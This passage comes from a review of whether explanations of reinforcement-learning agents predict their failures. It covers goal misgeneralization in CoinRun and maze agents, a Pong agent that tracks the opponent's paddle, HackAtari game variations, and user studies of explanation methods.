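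Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured the failure over 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. A standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude baseline that only ever moves right, right and up, or right and down collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's 3.63-point advantage could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs a lot from the one in the earlier paper, which used a different baseline.

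The failure is easy to prevent once it is known. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. Goal failures became rarer as the percentage rose, with a large improvement even at 2%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent collect coins placed anywhere. A forecast in 2020 would therefore have been useful, because changing perhaps one training level in fifty would have made the failure much rarer.

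Others have tried to avoid relying on a human forecast. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training methods that find levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. These methods reduced goal misgeneralization in gridworlds, though not in every case. Armstrong and colleagues instead gave a proprietary algorithm unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins. It produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person picked the second, and after training on it the agent collected 71.70% of coins. The algorithm identified the ambiguity, but it needed images in which someone had already moved the coin.

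### Why the explanation gave no warning

In training, the coin always appeared at the end of the level, just as the cheese always appeared in the corner of the maze, so the credit the display gave to the coin was consistent with the agent pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a gridworld with the same ambiguity, called DistShift, and researchers have deliberately built this kind of ambiguity into training data for small transformers.

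Hilton and colleagues came close to identifying the problem. Some attributions in their display had the wrong sign, and their best guess was that the network was dividing credit oddly between correlated objects, such as the coin and the long wall that both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. All these networks would behave alike in training but react quite differently to a coin in the middle of a level. In their 2020 analysis, the researchers mentioned the correlation as a reason to read attributions with care, but they did not suggest separating the two objects.

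In principle, an explanation can break this kind of tie when watching the agent cannot, because the coin and the wall may activate different parts of the network. Researchers could have tested this in 2020 by removing the coin feature, as Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature, and checking whether the agent still finished levels. If it did, that would have suggested that the agent did not need to detect the coin. It would not have proved this, since the network had more than one way to detect buzzsaws and might have had more than one way to detect coins.

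*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test of what an agent is after. An agent intends an outcome only if it would act differently when that outcome was guaranteed anyway. The standard CoinRun agent would run to the end even if the coin were guaranteed, so by this definition it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places passes the test. The definition is clear, but applying it requires altering the game or already knowing how the agent would act in the altered game.

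Another problem was that the value estimate only helps to train the policy, which chooses the agent's moves, so the agent can act in ways the value estimate doesn't predict. Koch and colleagues followed the value estimate through a level with a moved coin and saw it rise far more as the agent approached the end wall than when the coin was in view. In the later version of their paper, they compared value estimates with and without a coin, with a sample size of 950, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the value estimate had come to track the end wall. Then they made the end wall permeable. If the policy had learned to reach the wall, the agent should have stopped there, but it passed through in all 114 cases. The policy seems to have learned something more like "keep going right", so even a perfect explanation of the value estimate would have led to a wrong forecast here.

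Koch and colleagues thought of moving the coin by reasoning from the training set-up. They argued that an agent may fail wherever some simpler goal matches the true reward during training but not later, and in CoinRun "move right" is such a goal. A person could work this out from the rules of the game without looking inside the network, so it counts as a baseline forecast in the sense of the warehouse example. The forecast identified the damaging change, which the most thorough explanation of a CoinRun agent then available had not done. It could not establish beforehand whether this particular agent had learned the simpler goal.

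### Hilton's reply and the follow-up analysis

After finding the failure, Koch, Langosco and their colleagues used Hilton's tools to see what had happened to the coin feature. In levels with moved coins, the display generally no longer showed positive credit for the coin. When they extracted a new set of features from these levels, several of the features combined coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They took this as a sign that the network's detection of coins depended on the surroundings, but called the results somewhat inconclusive.

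Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several objections to this follow-up. The published network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the moved-coin game was based on a later version that lacks the velocity squares in the top left corner, so the network faced two changes at once. The missing squares could matter for the coin analysis because Hilton and colleagues had found that their coin feature also responded strongly to the velocity square when the agent was moving right at full speed. But the missing squares can't explain the whole failure, since agents trained and tested on the later version also ran past the coin.

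Hilton's other main objection was to how the team chose features. They had used the altered levels both to pick the most important features and to measure their attributions. The original coin feature might therefore have dropped off the list because its share of the attribution had shrunk, even if it still had some. Hilton suggested choosing the features on normal levels and then measuring them on altered ones. He also pointed out that a feature could lose attribution either because it activates less when the coin is somewhere unusual, or because the rest of the network gives it less weight even though it activates as before. The example images can also mislead, because they show only the most extreme cases, so a feature with a slight preference for coins can look like a coin detector.

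The objections matter for predicting failures from attributions. An attribution measured on normal levels reflects both what activates a feature and how the network uses it, and a change of environment can alter either.

The plain gradient heatmaps in Koch and colleagues' appendix come closest to a warning. They highlight the end wall strongly on both normal and altered levels, but the coin only occasionally. An analyst who saw only the maps from normal levels might well have suspected that the agent was relying on the wall. But the team made these maps when they already knew about the failure, and they caution that the coin could still have been somewhat important.

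### Looking for the coin, and the cheese, inside later agents

An agent that can't predict its own failure might still signal that something is wrong when it meets a misplaced coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever an alarm went off. Five of the alarms were based on the agent's uncertainty about which action to take. They mostly went off at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. Alarms based on unusual images or unusual internal activity did better, but no method beat asking for help at random moments.

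To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two idealized helpers on the altered game itself. The helper that received the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer, and it asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's late layers do not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because ledges may have been an easier cue for the second helper to learn. It fits with Hilton's findings if the network detects coins in its middle layers and drops the information before choosing an action. In that case, a coin feature in a middle layer shows that the network can detect coins but reveals very little about whether it pursues them.

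Researchers have continued to use heatmaps to study CoinRun agents, but not always in conditions that suit the method. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent, each trained on only ten levels. In Hilton's experiment, even agents trained on a thousand levels had few interpretable features.

The most thorough internal analysis since then examined a related agent, one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In 2023, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* identified eleven channels that visibly tracked the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity of such channels with activity from a different maze, the agent's behaviour stayed roughly the same if the cheese was in the same position in both mazes, and changed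 significantly if it was not. They could often steer the agent to a chosen spot by raising a single activation. So the network represented the intended goal, and the representation affected its moves. Yet in one maze the agent came within three squares of the cheese and then went to the top right corner, so finding the goal inside a network does not tell us when a competing tendency will override it.

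The researchers also tried to predict when the agent would reach the cheese. They looked only at mazes where it had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. A formula based on four distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, was right in 83.3% of new mazes. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 69.1%. The formula used nothing from inside the network. It also could not have served as a forecast before the change, because the researchers had fitted it to 8,000 mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere.

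Unusually for this field, the team wrote down some forecasts. Before publishing the results, TurnTrout asked readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to put probabilities on claims about the agent's behaviour and internal workings. The team had made its own predictions during the project. It correctly expected that the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after allowing for the walking distance, but it got the direction of another effect wrong. The successful prediction came from a theory of how training shapes agents, which the researchers had in mind before they examined this network.

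Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have taken forecasting from training much further. They trained maze agents in one or two stages to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. Their method predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone, by simulating how training would change a few numbers that represent how strongly features such as "red" or "cross" attract the agent. They report strong predictive accuracy, including for kinds of training history not used to fit the method. This is a demanding baseline for explanation methods because it forecasts behaviour in changed environments without examining the agent's network.

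A forecast from training history must be the same for two agents that differ only in their random seed, so it cannot predict differences in their behaviour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returned to the agents that had trained on a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Some seemed to prefer shape to colour. The study traced this to which colour channel (red, green or blue) each agent had arbitrarily come to use to detect its target. An agent's preference between a red line and a green line correlated clearly with its choice in the original test.

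## Pong: a readable policy that exposed a shortcut

Hilton and colleagues explained their CoinRun agent a year before anyone moved the coin, but nobody used the explanation to decide what to move. In the Atari game Pong, researchers read an agent's policy, came to suspect a shortcut, and then altered the game to check, which is the order that forecasting requires. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) so that a person can follow each step from the screen to the action.

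### From the screen to a decision tree

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that lets information through only as concepts people understand, such as the position of a ball. A SCoBot has two of these stages in a row. The first turns the recent frames into a list of objects, with properties such as type, colour, size, and current and previous position. The second applies a fixed menu of functions to the objects to compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The part that chooses the action receives nothing else. In symbols,

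s → Ω → Γ → a,

where s is the recent frames, Ω the objects, Γ the relations and a the action.

Neural networks are easier to train by reinforcement learning than decision trees, but people cannot read the networks. Delfosse and colleagues therefore used PPO to train a small network (two layers of 64 units) to choose actions, then used VIPER to distill it into a decision tree. In one frame of the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

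Being readable did not make the SCoBots play worse. After 20 million frames of training, they did about as well as ordinary deep agents, or better, on all nine games in the study. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the ordinary agents averaged 16.4.

### The opponent's paddle

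When Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one frame of Pong, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed to largely ignore the ball. This strategy made sense once they examined the opponent. The game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996.

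An agent can therefore stay level with the ball by staying level with the opponent. Suppose the ball is at height 100 and the opponent's paddle is at 97. An agent that copies the opponent is 3 pixels off, and it still returns the ball because its own paddle is 16 pixels tall. If the opponent stopped at 60 while the ball flew to 140, the same agent would be 80 pixels off and miss. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen, though they did not test this.

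Heatmaps of ordinary deep agents trained with PPO or DQN had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a good player would watch. They correctly included the opponent's paddle, which did turn out to matter to these agents, but they could not show that an agent was using it in place of the ball. The tree made this visible by showing which two objects the agent compared and how little the ball affected the decision.

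To check their suspicion, Delfosse and colleagues first hid the opponent, which went on playing invisibly. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents fell to about the level of random play (−20.7). The agents that learn from pixels had never seen a screen with only one paddle, so some of their drop could have come from the unfamiliar picture rather than the missing cue.

Freezing the opponent is a cleaner test. The opponent's paddle stays on the screen and moves normally as the ball approaches, but stops after returning the ball, just when the agent would need it as a guide. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues report that this change lowered PPO agents' scores from 16.0 to −12.6. PPO agents trained against the frozen opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game was no harder to win. A few human players lost most of their points in both versions, scoring −13.7 in the ordinary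 game and −12.2 against the frozen opponent.

This forecast clearly succeeded. The tree pointed to a specific change that nobody had thought to try in one of the simplest and best-known Atari games, and the change ruined the agents' play. But the researchers tested only changes they expected to do harm, and not any that the tree implied would be harmless, such as hiding the score display. We also don't know how many other damaging changes the tree would have missed. Two correct predictions about the same object can't establish the method's precision or recall.

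To remove the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues took the opponent out of the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden, so a strong player doesn't need to see its opponent. It can win by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. Training with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

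All of this depends on a good list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues read theirs from the console's memory, where it is nearly perfect. When they left 5% of objects off the list and added position errors of around 3 pixels, networks trained on it still did about as well in every game except Kangaroo. Someone also has to choose the relations in advance, and without them the trees did worse in six of the nine games. Lists of objects and distances also leave out some important information, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pacman.

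### From one agent's tree to another agent's failure

The tree described an agent that received a list of objects. The ordinary agents learned from pixels with a different kind of network, and nobody had a readable version of their policies, but the tree still led to a correct prediction about them. Blüml and colleagues later tested more kinds of agent against the frozen opponent, and the agents' scores show how far such a prediction extends. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are later variants of DQN, and IMPALA is a training method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The two agents with masks received a simplified picture showing little more than the objects.

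| Player | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 |
| Human participants | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

If an analyst had read the SCoBot's tree and predicted that every agent trained on Pong would start losing once the opponent froze, the prediction would have been right for five of the eight agents and wrong for three. IMPALA's drop is small enough to be chance, since the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. The agents with masks lost some points but still won comfortably, even though they had trained with the same algorithm as the PPO agent whose score collapsed.

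Nobody has established why these three agents held up. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's training procedure probably helped, and note that its network is more complex than the standard one. Their Pong results can't separate these causes, partly because the paper's main text and appendix give different networks for the PPO agent.

In Pong, following the ball and following the opponent earn almost the same reward, so any agent trained on the game, not just the SCoBot, could learn either rule. The tree drew attention to this pair of rules, which made it a good source of hypotheses about other agents, but it could not show which rule a particular pixel-based agent had learned. Someone could have reached the same hypothesis without a tree by studying how the opponent moves, although apparently nobody had. Greydanus and colleagues came closest in 2017, when they inferred from heatmaps that their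 Pong agent had overfit to its opponent. Most agents collapsed when the opponent was frozen, which fits that inference, but theirs was not among the agents tested.

A similar doubt applies to the network that VIPER's tree imitates. In ordinary Pong the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always level, so a tree that checks the paddle would imitate the network about as well as one that checks the ball. The distilled tree might therefore name the paddle even if the network mostly used the ball, and only the small delay between the ball's movement and the paddle's could reveal the difference. This isn't a problem when the tree itself plays the game, as in SCoBots, but it could seriously mislead a developer who distils a tree only to understand a network and then deploys the network.

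### HackAtari: a supply of changes to forecast

The frozen opponent is one of more than 224 variations across over 33 games in the 2025 version of HackAtari. Most are simplifications, which Blüml and colleagues define as changes that do not lower people's scores. If an agent does worse on a simplification, the drop cannot be attributed to a harder task.

To check that people do cope with changes to a game, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and gave each of them one of 15 games. The players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, and then played a variation for another 15. The paper's description of the experiment gives 128 participants, which matches the appendix, where 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions. That makes 128 a better figure than the 134 that appears once in the paper without explanation.

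People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, sharply in 11 of them. Scores fell slightly in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pacman, where it changes the maze. Everyone played the original first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it in a game such as Frostbite, where the average rose from about 1,400 to 7,500 once the ice floes stopped moving.

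The agents did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. That count depends on how Blüml and colleagues measure a change. They subtract the score of random play from each score before comparing:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] ÷ |old score − old random score|.

The formula gives a loss of more than half in Bowling, even though IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, because the score of random play rose more, from 63 to 90. Without Bowling, the count would be nine.

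The tree-based SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. Several variations only recolour objects, which hardly affects agents that work from a list of objects, whether a tree or a network makes the decisions, so the trees' readability does not fully explain this result. When a variation changed how the game worked, most of the object-based agents lost a lot of performance too.

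A large drop in score doesn't always reveal a shortcut either. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. This helps to explain why they scored 0 when the enemies were removed, but in the 2024 study, PPO agents trained without enemies from the start also scored 0. The original agents had learned what the reward encouraged, and PPO training didn't produce an agent that reached the joey even without enemies. Pong is different, because training with the frozen opponent produced an agent that won.

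The results Blüml and colleagues published would be useful for testing whether explanations predict failures, though they did not run such a test themselves. The results cover 32 variations of 17 games for up to six pixel-based agents. Unlike the 15 variations in the comparison with people, these include a fair number of harmless ones. An analyst could study explanations made in the original games, rank the variations by expected harm for each agent, and check whether that ranking matched the agents' actual scores better than a baseline forecaster's did.

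Some of these results would be hard to forecast. In Freeway, one variation stops all the cars, and another stops them at the edge of the screen. Both changes would seem to make the road easier to cross.

| Agent | Original Freeway | All cars stopped | All cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| MDQN | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The PPO and MDQN agents benefit when the cars stop at the edge and fail when they stop elsewhere. IMPALA shows the reverse pattern, and i-DQN fails in both cases. A heatmap that highlighted the cars would be accurate for all four agents but wouldn't distinguish these outcomes. To predict them, an analyst would need to know how each agent responds to a stopped car.

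Results from Breakout show that a finding about one agent may not hold for another. Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents could lose nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour. The DQN agent that Blüml and colleagues tested scored 123 in the original game and 144 with all the bricks coloured red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. The agents were different and the recolouring may have been too, so neither result refutes the other. But an analyst who had taken "DQN depends on the colour of the bricks" as a general rule would have made the wrong forecast for Blüml's agent.

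### Trees and rules in small worlds

Training the decision tree directly avoids the doubt about distillation. *SYMPOL*, a method in the thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, adjusts all the tree's cutoffs together by gradient descent, the way a network is trained. The finished tree is the agent's policy, so there is no network for it to misrepresent.

The thesis includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization in DistShift, a gridworld that shares CoinRun's ambiguity. It presents the tree the agent learned, then randomized versions of the gridworld, and then trees retrained on those versions. A reader can use the original tree to make a forecast before anyone moves the goal. If no node checks for the goal, the agent will reach it in a new place only by luck. This works because a gridworld has few features and its tree can stay small. The thesis notes that tree-based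 models struggle with complex inputs such as images and text.

Another approach is to leave the agent as it is and look for rules that fit its behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record what an agent does in many states and describe each state using a hand-written vocabulary of facts. A program then searches for the shortest set of logical rules that would produce the recorded actions. In their simulated warehouse, two agents carry requested shelves to a delivery point on an 11-by-10 grid. Under one learned rule, an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

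The rules read well but cover only a small part of what the agents do. Veronese and colleagues measure this with an activation rate:

activation rate = times the agent took an action and the rules implied it ÷ times the agent took that action.

For the complete set of rules, the rate rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules would therefore provide no basis for forecasting most of the agents' decisions. The rate is also generous because it measures recall, not precision. A rule that predicted "move forward" in every state would have an activation rate of 100% for that action, although it would often be wrong.

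Veronese and colleagues also compute their measures in warehouses more general than the one used in training, to find out which parts of the behaviour carry over. Computing an activation rate there requires running the agents in the new warehouse and recording what they do. A fall in the rate can therefore show that the old rules no longer describe the agents, but only after the environment has changed. A reader could use the rules beforehand to predict a damaging change, but the activation rate does not test such predictions.

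Searching for the shortest rules would not solve the problem in Pong. If two features nearly always go together in the recorded states, rules based on either will fit the actions about equally well. The program will then return the shorter rules, even though the agent may be using the other feature.

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) deals with this by separating the features. It looks for states where a mistake by a trained agent would be harmful, defined as states that the agent values at least as highly as any state it could reach next. From each of these states, it creates alternative environments by setting one feature to a new value, such as changing only a taxi passenger's destination. It keeps the alternatives that the agent has rarely or never encountered and runs the agent in each for a few steps.

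If the agent fails, the change may have made the task impossible. To rule this out, the method also trains policies that receive only some of the features and runs them in the same alternative environment. Suppose the taxi agent fails after the destination changes, but a policy that doesn't receive the passenger's description succeeds. Then the task was still possible, and the agent was probably using the description as a stand-in for the destination.

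Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on two small gridworlds where they had deliberately trained agents to use such a stand-in. In the taxi world, the method checked 16 states and raised an alarm for four, one for each possible destination, all at the moment when the taxi should drop off its passenger. In the traffic world, the agent had learned to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The method checked two states and raised an alarm for the one where the light was red and the car in front drove on. After the researchers retrained the agents to use the right features in those situations, the method raised no further alarms.

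The alarms were correct, but the method tries many changes in a simulator and reports which ones do harm, rather than forecasting a failure from an explanation. This is useful before deployment if the simulator is good enough. The experiments also favoured the method, because Gajcin and Dusparic knew which cue each agent relied on and limited the comparison policies to three or four sets of features, including a suitable one. A person still had to work out from the alarms which situations were dangerous.

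The method needs much more computation as the problem grows. If each of N features can take M values, every state has N × M alternatives, and the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. The taxi agent had only five features, yet the method ran it in about 140 alternative environments. An agent that learns from pixels has thousands of inputs, and changing one pixel would not separate the ball from the opponent's paddle.

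## User studies: can people forecast an agent's behaviour from its explanation?

The Pong tree led to a correct forecast because researchers read it and worked out what to change in the game. Most explanations depend on a reader, so even an accurate one is useless for forecasting if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Many user studies only ask participants how satisfied they are with an explanation or how well they feel they understand the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure people's opinions but not whether an explanation serves its purpose. They want researchers to also give participants tasks with right and wrong answers.

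### Simulation tests

In a simulation test, a person predicts what a system will do, and the experimenter compares the prediction with what the system does. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version that measures how much an explanation improves the predictions. The reader sees a question, a model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question. The reader then predicts again, this time with an explanation of the original answer. With human readers, some of the improvement may come from a second look, as in the hint-pixel study.

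People can pass a simulation test without knowing what the system relies on. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), 1,250 participants predicted the outputs of various algorithms. Those whose idea of the algorithm was completely right averaged 97.5% accuracy, but only 11% of participants had an idea that closely or completely matched the algorithm. Another 8% got at least 80% of their predictions right with an idea that matched poorly or not at all. Much like a shortcut in a neural network, a wrong idea that works in familiar situations may fail when the situation changes.

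In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) showed 39 people how two simulated robots moved around small grids, then asked them to predict the robots' routes in new layouts. One robot was a taxi that received a penalty of 1 for every step and an extra, undisclosed penalty for driving through mud. Suppose the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud in one layout, but drives through a patch in another to save four steps. The extra penalty for mud must then be between 2 and 4. Someone who works this out can predict the taxi's route in many new layouts, but not whether it would cross two patches to save six steps, because the extra penalty for two patches could be anywhere between 4 and 8.

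Each demonstration therefore leaves a set of rewards that would make the robot's behaviour optimal, and further demonstrations shrink the set. In CoinRun, more training levels would never have shrunk the set to a single goal, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

Narayan compared three ways of quizzing participants during the lessons and found no significant difference in how many routes they predicted correctly. Participants who reasoned about costs and rewards generally did better than those who copied earlier examples. But both robots always followed the best possible policy, so the study did not test whether people can foresee failures. Assuming that a robot sensibly pursues its intended reward works well for such robots, but it could badly mislead people about an agent that has learned a shortcut.

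### Steering an agent into unusual states

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict an agent's behaviour after its environment changed. The agent learned to reach a goal in a gridworld of four connected rooms. An agent that always starts in the top-left room may take nearly the same path every time, so recordings of its training don't show how it behaves elsewhere.

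Their method uses a second policy to take the agent off its usual path:

1. Run the agent in the training environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let the second policy control it for a fixed number of steps and move it somewhere it rarely goes.
3. Return control to the agent for the rest of the episode.
4. Show the viewer a video of what the agent does from there.

The second policy uses only legal moves, so it only puts the agent in states the agent can reach. Frost and colleagues didn't want to assume which states the agent would encounter in use, so they aimed to cover all reachable states evenly. In this small world they could write the second policy by hand.

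The experimenters recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant watched 10 videos and then answered 10 questions. One group saw the agent in unusual states. The two comparison groups saw ordinary recordings, either picked at random or chosen because they contained the moments when the agent was most certain of its next action.

In the behaviour task, participants saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. One of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed a visibly different kind of failure. In the performance task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from starting points in all four rooms.

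| Videos shown | Behaviour task: correct | Participants | Performance task: correct | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recordings | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Moments of high certainty | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Unusual states | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

The new method was significantly better than both alternatives on the behaviour task, but guessing would have scored 33%, and the other groups did badly. People who had watched random recordings chose a wrong video almost every time, so accurate footage of normal behaviour seems to have made their forecasts worse than guessing. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which would have led them to pick the successful policy.

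On the performance task, the differences between groups were not significant. This task used two agents, each able to succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. Frost and colleagues suggest testing the method on developers, who would have more time and experience than these participants.

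### Is this an explanation or a test?

The group that saw unusual states had watched the agent in the same kinds of states they were asked about. The experimenters had in effect already tried the change, and participants mainly had to remember what happened, so the task did not measure predictive power. A developer with the same simulator could count how often the agent reaches the goal from each room, which would be more reliable than a viewer's impression. The videos also show how the agent fails, which a count does not, and a viewer might generalize from the sampled states to others nearby. But the method is better described as a way of presenting test results than as an explanation of what the agent relies on.

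It also can't reveal failures that depend on states the agent cannot reach in the training environment. Frost and colleagues expect it to be of little use if the agent starts somewhere previously unreachable, or if the rules of movement change everywhere. The moved coin in CoinRun is an example, because no sequence of legal moves in training takes the agent to a level with the coin in the middle. The videos would have shown the agent running to the end and collecting the coin as usual.

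### Guessing the agent's goal

Gyevnar and Towers compare several tasks that could show whether an explanation helps people debug an agent. Predicting the next action is easy to score, but an agent may take thousands of actions, and a single one reveals little about its plan. Predicting the overall goal covers a longer period, but experimenters have to train a separate agent for each candidate goal. Predicting a short-term goal would be a useful compromise, but nobody has an objective way to determine what an agent's short-term goal really is.

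In the task closest to forecasting failures, participants identify which change to the situation would make the agent act differently. For example, they might have to say whether moving a villager or removing an enemy would change what a soldier does next. The new action could be the right response to the new situation, so experimenters would still have to check whether it does any harm.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the goal task with 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions with each kind of explanation.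 In the table, "confident" combines the two highest of five confidence ratings.

| Explanation | Correct | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
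| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Only the videos let people identify all four goals clearly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. The reward chart helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people pick the wrong goal when the features they consider important for a goal differ from the ones the network uses.

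Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With the videos, more confident answers were more often correct, apart from a handful at the lowest rating. But with the saliency maps, participants answered confidently nearly half the time while doing no better than chance. When they saw the sentence about the next action, their accuracy was 30% for confident answers and 21% for very confident ones. They also rated that sentence almost as easy to understand as the video (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), so ratings alone would not have shown that it led to about half as many correct answers.

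The study had no group without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including one, and suggest that a plain description of the next action could sometimes serve as the baseline instead. Compared with that description, the videos scored 24 percentage points higher and the saliency maps 6 points lower.

As in Frost and colleagues' study, footage of the agent's behaviour helped most. It could help here because the four Ms. Pacman agents behave differently in the ordinary game, whereas footage from training in the cheese maze would not have revealed the agent's goal. The participants also chose from four options, one of which was correct. Someone examining the CoinRun agent would first have had to think of "keep going right" as a possible goal.

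### When the reader knows that something went wrong

Other studies give people a known fault and ask them to find its cause. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a simulated driver that drove normally until it was in lane 2 above another car on the screen, and then tried to hit other cars. They showed 13 graduate students two examples of the collisions and asked what triggered this behaviour. Eight students could search a library of clips by describing the situations they wanted to see, and the other five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important.

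Four of the eight students who could search named the exact trigger in the end, compared with one of the five who could not. While the students checked their ideas, the average score on a scale from 0 to 3 rose from 1.0 to 1.9 in the group with search and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 in the group without it. The groups are too small to rule out chance, but being able to look for counterexamples plausibly helped, because three of the five students without search abandoned the correct answer. A student who found the trigger could forecast the next crash, but only because the library already contained earlier crashes.

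In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify the environment change behind an agent's poor performance. They deliberately overfit an agent that made coffee in a game world, then moved, removed or blocked objects. Seventy people watched it fail or work inefficiently and had to name the altered object and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. About half also saw generated images of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly, and these images significantly improved their understanding. The agent had never encountered an altered layout in training, so the images may have resembled the original layout, and participants could have found the change by comparing them with the altered one. Singh and colleagues hope such images will help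 people steer agents by rearranging the agents' surroundings. That would require people to forecast behaviour, but participants in this study only diagnosed failures they had already watched.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a map on which a team of agents had failed a task, with an explanation of which conditions the team had not met. They then predicted what would happen on a second map. Their predictions were better with this explanation than with a simpler one, but the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without any explanation.

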